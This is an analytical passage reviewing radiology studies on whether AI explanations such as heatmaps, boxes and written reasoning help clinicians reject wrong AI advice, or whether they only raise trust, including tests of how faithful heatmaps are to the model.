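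The count also depends on how the reviewers classified each study. They listed the 2023 experiment with arrows as having no effect, but its participants overall rated annotated advice 0.25 points higher than plain advice, a statistically significant difference on a scale that included trust. The classification is fair for radiologists alone, but using the result for all the physicians would make the count five out of seven.

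One study in the review bears directly on accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues had 13 radiologists assess knee images and used the radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the study showed no association between confidence and accuracy. But this is better evidence that radiologists can misjudge their own accuracy than that they misjudge AI.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. The individual results are therefore hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement if radiologists had been ignoring a good tool but a problem if they had been following a bad one.

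### High ratings for reasoning models

Developers of newer models that write out their reasoning have also asked radiologists for their opinions. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model that goes through a chest X-ray region by region, discusses possible diagnoses and drafts a report. Two radiologists, each with more than ten years in practice, tried it on ten X-rays. They reported each X-ray first without AI, then saw it with a bare list of the abnormalities the model had found, and finally with the full reasoning and draft report, with a short distraction between viewings.

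The radiologists mostly agreed that the full reasoning had improved their final decision, but mostly disagreed that the bare list had. They also rated the reasoning about half a point higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, for increasing their confidence. On abnormal X-rays, their average reporting time fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to 2.5 minutes with the reasoning and the draft.

Myronenko and colleagues describe cases where the model helped. In one, it identified a displaced windpipe that a radiologist had overlooked. In another, it gave reasons for diagnosing a granuloma (a small, usually harmless lump of inflamed tissue), and the diagnosis later proved correct. But they didn't score the radiologists' reports against a reference diagnosis in this evaluation, so we can't tell whether the radiologists made fewer errors overall. Scoring them would have helped only a little, because with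 two radiologists and ten X-rays, a single changed reading would move the accuracy by 5 percentage points.

In the questionnaire, the radiologists agreed that the AI "did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions". But radiologists who have accepted a wrong diagnosis usually think it's right, so they can't report that the AI misled them. Finding that out requires comparing their diagnoses with the correct ones.

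The order of the conditions also favoured the reasoning. When the radiologists saw it, they were looking at the same X-ray for the third time, and they could copy the draft report instead of dictating their own. Both would save time even if the reasoning was useless.

Myronenko and colleagues did test the accuracy of the model by itself, on 518 X-rays from a different source than its training images. They used the F1 score, which combines correct detections (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed findings (FN):

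F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The model scored 88% for lung opacity, a general term for any abnormally white area, but 47% for lung lesions and 20% for fractures. Rearranging the formula gives the number of errors for each correct detection:

(FP + FN) / TP = 2 × (1/F1 − 1)

For lung lesions, that is about 2.2 errors for every correct detection, and for fractures it is eight. The first figure would matter to the smoker's radiologist, who has to decide between a nodule and the end of a rib. She could not have learned it from two radiologists' favourable experience with ten X-rays, because such a small set may have contained few of the cases the model handles badly.

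The same team has since built a similar model for chest and abdominal CT. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a study they call preliminary, in which expert radiologists gave favourable confidence ratings and reported spending half as much time, on average, on interpretation and reporting. The accuracy figures in the abstract, including an average F1 score of 0.614 on a public set of chest CT scans, are for the model working alone. The researchers warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect the model's internal computation. Such an explanation could raise a radiologist's confidence even when the diagnosis is wrong.

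## Whether explanations help radiologists reject wrong advice

When the software is right, a radiologist who checks its reasons and one who merely finds them convincing will both give the right answer. When it is wrong, the radiologist who checks should catch the mistake, while the other will probably repeat it. Researchers therefore have to include some wrong advice to test whether explanations improve radiologists' judgement or only persuade them. They also have to record how often radiologists accept the right advice.

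Let f_R be the share of right advice that a radiologist follows and f_W the share of wrong advice that she follows. A simple measure of how well she tells them apart is

discrimination = f_R − f_W

If an explanation makes all advice equally more persuasive, a radiologist follows more of both the right and the wrong advice, and the difference between the two shares, her discrimination, stays the same. If it helps her check the advice, the difference grows. But it could also make her warier of everything the software suggests. Suppose she goes from following 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice to following 75% and 25%. She repeats fewer of the software's mistakes, but her discrimination is still 50 points. If the software is right 80% of the time, she would reject right advice in 12 more cases out of 100 and wrong advice in only three more.

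### Altered advice on mammograms

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from heatmaps. From March to June 2024, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. At intervals of at least a month, they read the whole set first unaided, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like recommendation, and finally with the recommendation plus a Grad-CAM heatmap.

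The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope describes the shift as plausible and not obviously wrong. Six radiologists each read 60 altered cases, which makes 360 readings with wrong advice in each AI session. The advice appeared before the radiologist's own decision in half of these readings and after a first read in the other half.

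| When the wrong advice appeared | Radiologists followed it, AI alone | Radiologists followed it, AI plus heatmap | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before their decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.71) |
| After a first read | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.61 (0.48 to 0.78) |

The researchers call the first kind of error automation bias and the second "anchoring-related revision bias". The second name is a little confusing, and "wrongful revision" describes the error better. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, define anchoring as fixating on initial information despite later evidence, but these radiologists gave up a correct first impression because of the AI's later suggestion.

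Reading the mammogram first gave surprisingly little protection, since the two rates without heatmaps are almost the same. The rates aren't quite comparable, because a radiologist can only wrongly revise a first read that was correct. Some of the 180 first reads were presumably wrong already, which makes the second rate more worrying. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane, 2026) still advises residents to form their own reading before opening the AI output. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with dog X-rays supports that advice better than Pesapane's own experiment does.

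The adjusted odds ratios point to a smaller benefit than the percentages. Following wrong advice 36.1% of the time corresponds to odds of 0.361 / 0.639 = 0.565. Multiplying by the adjusted odds ratio gives

0.565 × 0.56 = 0.316, or a rate of about 24%

which is well above the 17.8% in the table. Calculated directly from the counts, the odds ratios are 0.38 and 0.41, both outside the confidence intervals for the adjusted ones. An adjusted ratio needn't match a raw one, but AuntMinnieEurope's article gives no reason for such a wide gap. The fall might therefore be closer to a third than a half.

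Less experienced radiologists made more of these errors. When the advice came first, the low-experience group followed it in 41.7% of readings without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The high-experience group followed it in 30.0% of readings without heatmaps, and made a biased decision in about one altered case in six with them. The less experienced radiologists improved by more percentage points, but they started with a higher error rate, and the proportional improvement was fairly similar in both groups. Each group had only two people, so one unusual reader could have produced the differences between the groups.

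### Practice or better judgement

The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third session, after they had read the same 200 mammograms twice, once with the AI. A month's gap helps them forget individual cases, but not that the AI's recommendations had often looked slightly off. They could therefore have become better at rejecting wrong advice by the third session even if the heatmaps were useless.

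There is some evidence that the radiologists had not simply become suspicious of the AI, which would have led them to reject more of its good advice too. When the AI's recommendations were unaltered, diagnostic accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. Radiologists who ignored the AI altogether should have stayed near 86.2%, unless practice with the cases had improved their own readings.

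Judging the heatmaps, though, requires comparing the AI with and without them, and AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report radiologists' accuracy on those cases when they used the AI without heatmaps. If it was 88%, the heatmaps helped radiologists accept right advice as well as reject wrong advice. If it was 92%, the heatmaps led radiologists to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The figures that compare the two AI sessions cover only f_W.

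### The altered-label problem

The heatmaps may also not have matched the wrong advice. Grad-CAM works backwards from the network's score for a particular answer. If the researchers changed the recommendation after making the heatmap, the radiologists saw the wrong advice alongside a heatmap for the network's original recommendation. AuntMinnieEurope's article doesn't make clear whether the researchers kept the original heatmaps or made new ones for the altered categories.

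Suppose a mammogram shows an irregular mass. The network grades it 4, suspicious enough for a biopsy, and its heatmap highlights the mass. The researchers then change the grade to 3, "probably benign", which usually means a follow-up scan in about six months, but leave the heatmap unchanged. The radiologist sees the heatmap highlighting a mass that looks like cancer, so she looks again and rejects the advice. The heatmap helped her because the network had correctly detected the cancer before the researchers changed the grade.

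In a real failure, a network that grades the mass too low has probably found little in it to raise the score, so the bright patch may be somewhere else in the breast. The heatmap then draws the radiologist's attention away from the cancer, or gives her no reason to look at it again. If the researchers kept the original heatmaps, the experiment may have tested whether radiologists can spot a mismatch that the researchers introduced.

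The mismatch would matter less if the researchers had raised the grade instead, because a patch on a harmless-looking lump looks much the same whether the label is 3 or 4. They could check the result with their existing data, provided they shifted grades in both directions. If heatmaps helped mainly when the grade was too low, the mismatch probably explains much of the benefit. The result is more likely to carry over to real errors if heatmaps helped equally in both directions.

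Making new heatmaps for the altered grades would have removed the most obvious mismatch, but it wouldn't have reproduced a real failure either. The network's actual output would still have been the original grade, and the new heatmaps would only have shown which features came closest to supporting a different one.

Radiologists would plausibly notice when an AI's explanation doesn't match its advice. In the breast-lesion study led by Jungmann and Ziegelmayer, trust in the algorithm depended mostly on its stated certainty combined with a reasonable heatmap. People without medical training can sometimes benefit from the explanation of a wrong answer too. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of how lay people understand radiology reports, describes tasks where both the participants and the AI were wrong at first, but seeing the AI's explanation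 led people to the right answer.

But a misplaced heatmap is a poor warning of wrong advice if heatmaps are often misplaced when the advice is right. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark that checked whether the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, so the brightest point missed the lesion in about six cases out of ten, and the score was the same when the researchers counted only cancers that the network had classified correctly. A radiologist who rejected advice whenever the heatmap was misplaced would have rejected a lot of good advice. The networks in that benchmark may have been worse at locating cancers than the one Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues used, but a hospital would need to know how its own tool performs before teaching radiologists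 to treat a misplaced heatmap as a sign of error.

Pesapane writes in his essay that heatmaps show "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He writes that radiologists should treat them as a prompt to look again.

### Biased advice for hospital clinicians

In a much larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found that image-based explanations gave clinicians almost no protection against wrong AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. According to The Hospitalist, they were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic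 obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Some predictions came from ordinary models and others from models the researchers had made systematically biased.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* found that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the lowered accuracy as 61.7%, so accuracy without AI was 73.0%. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9%. Explanations therefore recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points, which was not a statistically significant difference.

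The same clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations than when they had no AI. A hospital that tested the explanations only with a model that was working properly would have judged them helpful.

This result contradicts the mammography experiment less than it seems to. Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician six AI predictions. If half of these were biased, each group gave roughly 700 answers to biased advice, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better. Halving the harm from biased advice would have been a gain of about 5.7 points, which is within that interval. The trial therefore rules out that the explanations removed most of the harm, but not that they had a benefit proportionally as large as the one in the mammography experiment.

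These clinicians might also have gained less from explanations than radiologists would, because hospital physicians look at chest X-rays but don't interpret them all day, and may not know whether a highlighted area is a sensible place to find pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that developers still have a lot to do to explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians understand. An editorial published with the trial argued, however, that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make such errors worse.

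### A box on a chest X-ray

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a small pilot that is closer to the smoker's X-ray. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. A chest radiologist, not a real AI, chose the "normal" or "abnormal" result for each X-ray, and 12 of the 90 results were wrong.

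The first session had no AI. In two others, the radiologists saw only the AI's result, and they believed in one session but not the other that the patient's record would include it. In the final session they again believed the record would include the result, and each "abnormal" result came with a box around the suspicious area. The researchers dropped one radiologist who had guessed that the study was about the radiologists' own behaviour.

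| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "normal" (4 cases) | False alarms when the AI result was wrongly "abnormal" (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the record, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept in the record, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

With boxes, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had supposedly missed (p = 0.04). But the software drew boxes only for "abnormal" results, so those X-rays had none, and the radiologists can't have rejected the wrong advice by examining an explanation. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved effort, which left the radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones.

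Practice could also explain the fall from 33.0% to 20.7%, since the radiologists were reading these X-rays for the fourth time and had found nearly all four cancers when they first read them unaided. Five radiologists each read four cases, giving only 20 readings, so the fall amounts to two or three decisions.

The boxes did appear on the false alarms, but the evidence there is weaker. The fall from 86.0% to 80.5% is about two decisions out of 40 and was not statistically significant. These X-rays were hard even without AI, when radiologists wrongly ordered a CT scan in about half of the readings. A box around a shadow that already looks like a nodule gives a radiologist little reason to change her mind. In the smoker's case, the box would surround the end of the first rib, the spot already in doubt.

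Boxes did help when the AI was right. Radiologists correctly ordered more CT scans for patients with cancer when the result came with a box than without one (p < 0.001). Prinster and colleagues found a similar pattern with their boxes.

Radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the session where they thought the AI's result would be deleted, and the fall was as large as the one with boxes. The order of the two sessions without boxes varied between radiologists, so practice is a less likely explanation here. Bernstein and colleagues think the radiologists were reluctant to have a disagreement with the AI on record. If so, some of them may have followed advice they already doubted, and a better explanation wouldn't necessarily change that.

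### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Readers | Wrong advice | Who saw the explanation | Errors without explanation | Errors with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Grade shifted by one category | Everyone, in the last session | 36.1% and 33.9% | 17.8% and 17.2% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Predictions from biased models | One of two random groups | 38.3% | 36.1% |
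| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | "Normal" and "abnormal" swapped | Everyone, in the last session | 33.0% and 86.0% | 20.7% and 80.5% |

*The error rates for the first experiment count wrong advice that radiologists followed. The others count wrong diagnoses or decisions.*

Of the differences between the studies, the order of the sessions seems most likely to explain the differing results. Both experiments that found a statistically significant benefit tested explanations last, while the trial with randomly assigned groups found only a small, uncertain benefit. Two other experiments that assigned explanations at random also found no clear protection against wrong advice. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, physicians did about equally badly on wrong advice with boxes and with typical examples, but no group saw the advice alone, so the experiment can't show whether either explanation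 was better than none. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer that gave little or no explanation.

Order probably isn't the full explanation. Senoner and colleagues also found that radiologists with heatmaps overruled wrong predictions more often, so the favourable evidence comes from more than one experiment.

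The type of error may matter as much. Two competent radiologists often disagree by one category, so a heatmap might be enough to return a reader who was already undecided between grades 3 and 4 to her own view. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had to diagnose a patient's disease, with advice from models that had a consistent bias. Even for BI-RADS grades, heatmaps don't always prevent errors. Dratsch and colleagues' pretend system had one, and radiologists still made many errors when its advice was wrong.

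Errors also differ in whether the explanation contains any sign of them. Step-by-step reasoning can include a claim that a radiologist knows to be false, and a heatmap can highlight a part of the lung that has nothing to do with the diagnosis. But a box around a rib that the software has mistaken for a nodule contains no such sign. Neither does good reasoning for a wrong diagnosis that fits the images, as may have happened in Song and colleagues' experiment.

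Findings that the AI misses are the hardest case, because a tool that marks only what it has found gives the radiologist no explanation to check. These misses caused a lot of trouble for the readers in Taib and colleagues' study.

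## Whether the benefit comes from the explanation or from added information

Suppose a radiologist is scrolling through the dozens of slices in a head CT scan. The software reports a bleed and puts a box around a faint grey streak that she had passed over. She looks again and agrees. The box helped by showing her where to look, and a colleague could have helped as much by pointing at the screen. It didn't show how the software recognised the bleed.

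When annotations make readers more accurate, as they did on difficult scans in Gaube and colleagues' head CT trial, the gain may come from the location information alone. The clearest evidence for this comes from experiments with no working AI behind the advice, where the annotations had no model to explain. In Bernstein and colleagues' pilot, boxes still helped radiologists when the advice was right. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube's team, correct advice with arrows helped physicians who weren't radiologists.

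Besides the practice effect from always testing the boxes last, Bernstein and colleagues' result has another possible explanation, which is that the boxes may have persuaded radiologists rather than helped them find the cancer. A box may have looked more definite than the word "abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues asked only whether the patient needed a CT scan, and they acknowledge that a radiologist who correctly answered yes may have been looking at the wrong spot. Showing the location also does not always help. *Fool Me Once?* cites a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues in which maps showing the location of lung nodules on chest X-rays did not improve performance.

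Other kinds of explanation also add information, such as a certainty score or, in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the slightly better diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning.

### Location as the explanation

There is a good case that the distinction between explanation and added information doesn't matter much. A radiologist checks a claimed bleed by looking at it, so the most useful explanation anyone can give her is where it is. She can act on a colleague's opinion without knowing how his brain recognised the bleed, and she may not need to know how a network did it either. On this view, a box marking the finding is a complete explanation for a detection task, because it lets her check the claim in a few seconds without searching the whole scan.

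That argument works best when the radiologist has overlooked something. It works less well for the smoker's X-ray, because the radiologist has already found the shadow and wants to know whether it's a nodule or the end of a rib, so a box around it adds nothing. She would learn more from knowing whether the software had responded to the shadow's edge, its density or its similarity to the same spot on the other side.

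It can also be wrong to expect an explanation to mark a location. The mammography review by Pesapane and colleagues discusses models that predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next few years, when there may be no lesion to mark yet. In one study of such a model, the explanations for cancers that appeared within about a year resembled those for a visible lesion, while those for cancers more than three years away reflected general features of the breast. A diffuse heatmap might be accurate for a long-term prediction, though it would be a failure in a tool for finding cancers.

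The distinction also affects what a hospital should buy and how to test it. If radiologists benefit from being shown where to look, a plain box on the image is enough, and the hospital needs to test how often the box is in the right place. If they benefit from seeing what the model relied on, the hospital needs to test whether the explanation reflects the model's computation, which is much harder.

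### Whether heatmaps show what the model used

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* separates two properties of a heatmap. A heatmap is plausible if it marks what a radiologist would expect, such as the lesion, and faithful if it shows what the model used. For example, some models for detecting a collapsed lung have learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A heatmap over the drain would be faithful but implausible, and would expose a serious fault in the model. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap is more worrying, because a radiologist can't tell by looking at it that it is unfaithful.

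Many tests measure only whether an explanation is plausible. For example, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) scores heatmaps by how much they overlap with the known lesion. This is a reasonable way to test heatmaps as a location aid, but a model could identify a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it while its heatmap happens to cover the lung.

Researchers had found problems with both properties before 2025. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) summarises earlier work in which heatmaps located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did, several methods failed repeatability tests, and some maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network's learned weights. Those maps can't depend much on what the network learned. Grad-CAM was the most accurate of the common methods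 in a 2022 comparison by Saporta and colleagues, which *Fool Me Once?* cites.

Chapagai and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network was convolutional, the type Grad-CAM was designed for. The other was a vision transformer, a newer type that divides the image into patches and compares them.

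On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's map located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the training hospital, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is an easier target because it takes up a large part of the image.

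The overall figures may slightly understate how accurate heatmaps are in practice, since radiologists would normally see one only when the software had flagged something. Among findings that the convolutional network correctly flagged at the second US hospital, the heatmap's brightest point was in the right area 68.7% of the time. An error rate of nearly a third is still high for a tool whose main benefit may be showing where to look.

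Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether heatmaps could reveal false alarms. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the heatmap inside the chest region / share of the image covered by that region

If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heatmap, the concentration is 1.6, which is typical of the convolutional network's maps. Concentration was similar for correct and incorrect flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with scores furthest above the cut-off reduced it to 42.1%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by heatmap concentration slightly raised the false-alarm rate.

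This result counts against the simple rule that advice is more likely to be right when its heatmap is in a sensible region. The test can't show that heatmaps are useless to radiologists, because the score depended only on whether the map was on the chest. A map centred on the wrong lung would have scored well, but a radiologist would notice the error at once.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from such a rule. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks like their convolutional one, the heatmap is a rearrangement of the score. These networks average each feature map A^k over its Z cells, multiply each average by a learned weight w_k and add a constant b:

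y = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

The Grad-CAM weight α_k is then w_k / Z, so the score becomes

y = b + Σ_ij (Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

The part in brackets is the value of one heatmap cell before the software removes the negative values. These values and the constant add up to the score, so a high score tends to produce a bright patch somewhere, whether or not there is a nodule. The patch shows the radiologist which part of the grid contributed to the score, but it isn't further evidence that the score is right.

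### Tests that hide part of the image

A more direct test of faithfulness is to hide the areas that a heatmap marks as most important and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. If it falls no faster than when random areas are hidden, the heatmap probably missed what the model was using.

The result depends a good deal on how researchers hide the areas. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. They averaged the model's confidence as they hid more and more of the scan, so a lower score means a more faithful heatmap. When they covered areas in black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random hiding scored 0.355, which is nearly the same. When they instead made the transformer ignore those areas, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random hiding scored 0.512.

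The black patches were probably at fault. They make a scan look unlike those the network was trained on, so its confidence falls wherever they are placed. With the better method, Grad-CAM clearly identified areas that affected the model's output. This is some of the best recent evidence in favour of heatmaps, although it comes from one network that classified only 57% of scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues also found that most of the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in cancer cases, but differed considerably in how faithfully they reflected the model. Radiologists therefore couldn't have identified the most faithful method by checking which map covered the tumour.

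Comparing heatmap methods doesn't settle the question either. In the supplement to *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues compare their Grad-CAM maps with those from two other methods on eight X-rays, and find them closer to one than to the other. Chapagai and colleagues likewise found good agreement between some methods and weak agreement between others. Even close agreement wouldn't prove that the maps were faithful, because similar methods can share a fault.

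### What clinicians made of real heatmaps

Clinicians have often disagreed with heatmaps from working models. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed Grad-CAM heatmaps to 12 UK reporting radiographers, who have extra training to write diagnostic reports. Each looked at 18 X-ray examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder and marked any abnormality before seeing the heatmap.

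In the 144 readings where the radiographers saw something abnormal, they agreed perfectly with the heatmap in 22.2%, partly in 31.9% and not at all in 45.8%. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the same network's yes-or-no answer on 26 of 30 examinations (86.7%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the radiographers judged heatmaps image by image and diagnoses for a whole examination. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the network often gave an answer they agreed with while its heatmap marked an area they disagreed with.

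That could happen because the network used a clue away from the fracture, or because it used the right clue and the heatmap misrepresented this. The radiographers couldn't tell which, and the results don't show it either. The study also had no independent diagnosis, so the radiographers' majority view served as the correct answer.

Rainey and colleagues report that radiographers trusted the AI more when they agreed with its heatmap (a correlation of about 0.58). This figure is hard to interpret because it covers 645 ratings, but only 144 readings had a usable measure of agreement. If the link is real, a heatmap builds trust mainly by matching what the reader already thinks. Only two of the 216 answers about changing a diagnosis were a definite yes.

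Radiologists were even less impressed in a study of distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that classified about 95% of muscle MRI images correctly. Seven radiologists reviewed five of its heatmaps. They called some "fairly useful", but most of their comments were critical. They said some highlights were too broad, incomplete or outside the relevant muscle, and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

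Their complaints match the measurements. On average, about 30% of the heatmap's intensity fell inside the diseased areas outlined by a senior radiologist, while 48% to 97% of the area that each of the seven radiologists marked did. The heatmap figure ranged from 6% in one image to 80% in another, so five examples are too few to judge the method.

The heatmaps also did badly on a test of faithfulness. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred each image starting with the most highlighted parts, then repeated the test starting with the least highlighted. On average, the order made almost no difference to the network's output. The maps may have missed what the network used, or the evidence may have been spread so widely that no small area mattered much. Blurring may also have failed to remove the evidence properly, given how much the method of hiding mattered in the breast MRI study.

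The radiologists distrusted a model that was usually right, apparently because its explanations were poor. But they didn't use it to make diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps would have made them less accurate.

Few studies test explanations on radiologists. In their mammography review, Pesapane and colleagues searched for studies published from January 2015 to January 2026 and found 14 that explained a model's output with heatmaps or other methods. Five offered only examples that looked sensible, seven measured the quality of the explanations on their own data, and two checked them at another site or on another dataset. None tested whether the explanations helped radiologists. The review leaves out conference papers and preprints, and it doesn't include the experiment in which six breast radiologists read altered advice with heatmaps. But adding one or two such studies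 would still leave most of these methods untested on radiologists.

### A sham explanation as the control

Researchers could use a placebo-style control to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the information it carries. Every radiologist would get the same advice, but each group would see something different beside it. The accuracy figures here are invented.

| What accompanies the same flag | Accuracy |
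|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A sham heatmap in a random part of the lung | 79% |
| A plain circle at the genuine heatmap's brightest point | 85% |
| The genuine heatmap | 86% |

In this example, location adds 5 percentage points of accuracy and the rest of the heatmap adds only 1. If accuracy had stayed at 80% with the circle, the benefit would have come from something else in the heatmap, such as its shape or spread. If the sham heatmap had raised accuracy as much as the genuine one, radiologists would have been responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

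The circle has to mark the brightest part of the heatmap, even if that's the wrong place. If an expert drew it around the real nodule, it would give radiologists better information than the heatmap does, and would probably help them more for that reason alone.

The sham is harder to design. A heatmap in a random place would send the radiologist to the wrong part of the lung, so comparing it with the genuine heatmap would exaggerate the genuine one's benefit. A better sham would be a coloured patch with the same centre, size and brightness as the genuine heatmap, but a shape unrelated to the network's computation. If radiologists did equally well with both, the details of that computation would not have helped them. Researchers would also have to create the sham without using the correct diagnosis, or it could give clues about whether the advice was right, as the heatmaps may have done in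 the experiment with altered mammogram grades.

A sham version of written reasoning could be a paragraph of equal length that repeats the case description and names the same location but gives no reason for the diagnosis. The lengths need to match because a longer answer can look more thorough and take longer to read. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the step-by-step reasoning was three times as long as the short answer, so the two differed in length as well as reasoning.

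Searches of PubMed and a preprint archive found no reader study in medical imaging with a sham or random heatmap. Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations outside medicine and measured trust rather than diagnoses.

*Fool Me Once?* comes closest to such a test. The participants were doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. They saw the advice alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Three experienced radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right.

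Averaged over all the cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, but it did vary with the quality of the explanation. When good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, participants who saw both a heatmap and text were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those without an explanation. When the advice was wrong, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the diagnosis if it came with well-rated text than if it came without an explanation.

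This is evidence against the idea that any explanation works as well as any other. But it doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the right location from the benefit of insight into the model. A heatmap that marks the right place counts as factually correct, so participants may have done better with good heatmaps only because they marked the right place. The researchers distinguish this kind of correctness from faithfulness, which they didn't test.

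## How a study can separate accuracy from trust

Compared with radiologists who see a sham heatmap, those who see a genuine one might rate the tool more highly, follow it more often, or get more diagnoses right. Any of these can happen without the others, so an experiment has to measure them separately, and none of the usual measures is complete.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves out |
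|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Opinions of the tool, usually after many cases | Whether readers followed the tool when it was right |
| Confidence rating | How sure readers are of their own diagnoses | Whether those diagnoses are right |
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the advice | Whether readers would have given that answer anyway |
| Switching | How often readers change their first answer after seeing the advice | Whether the change was for the better |
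| Final accuracy | How often the final answer is right | Whether readers judged the advice or simply accepted it |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which recorded an answer before the advice appeared. With that first answer, researchers can calculate two more informative rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

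relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

The prostate MRI experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues shows why both rates are useful. Its published figures imply that the radiologists corrected 29 of about 109 wrong answers when the AI was right (27%), and kept about 64 of 72 right answers when it was wrong (89%). They rarely switched to the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected most of its correct ones when their own were wrong. A reader could not infer this from their average trust rating, which was 3 out of 5.

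These rates still leave out every case where the radiologist and the AI agreed from the start. If both were wrong, a heatmap highlighting an obviously irrelevant part of the image might make the radiologist reconsider, but neither rate would count that.

The review also reports that highlighting features or showing examples had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments it covers. But 20 of those 22 experiments used novices, so this is weak evidence about radiologists.

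### A single score for appropriate reliance

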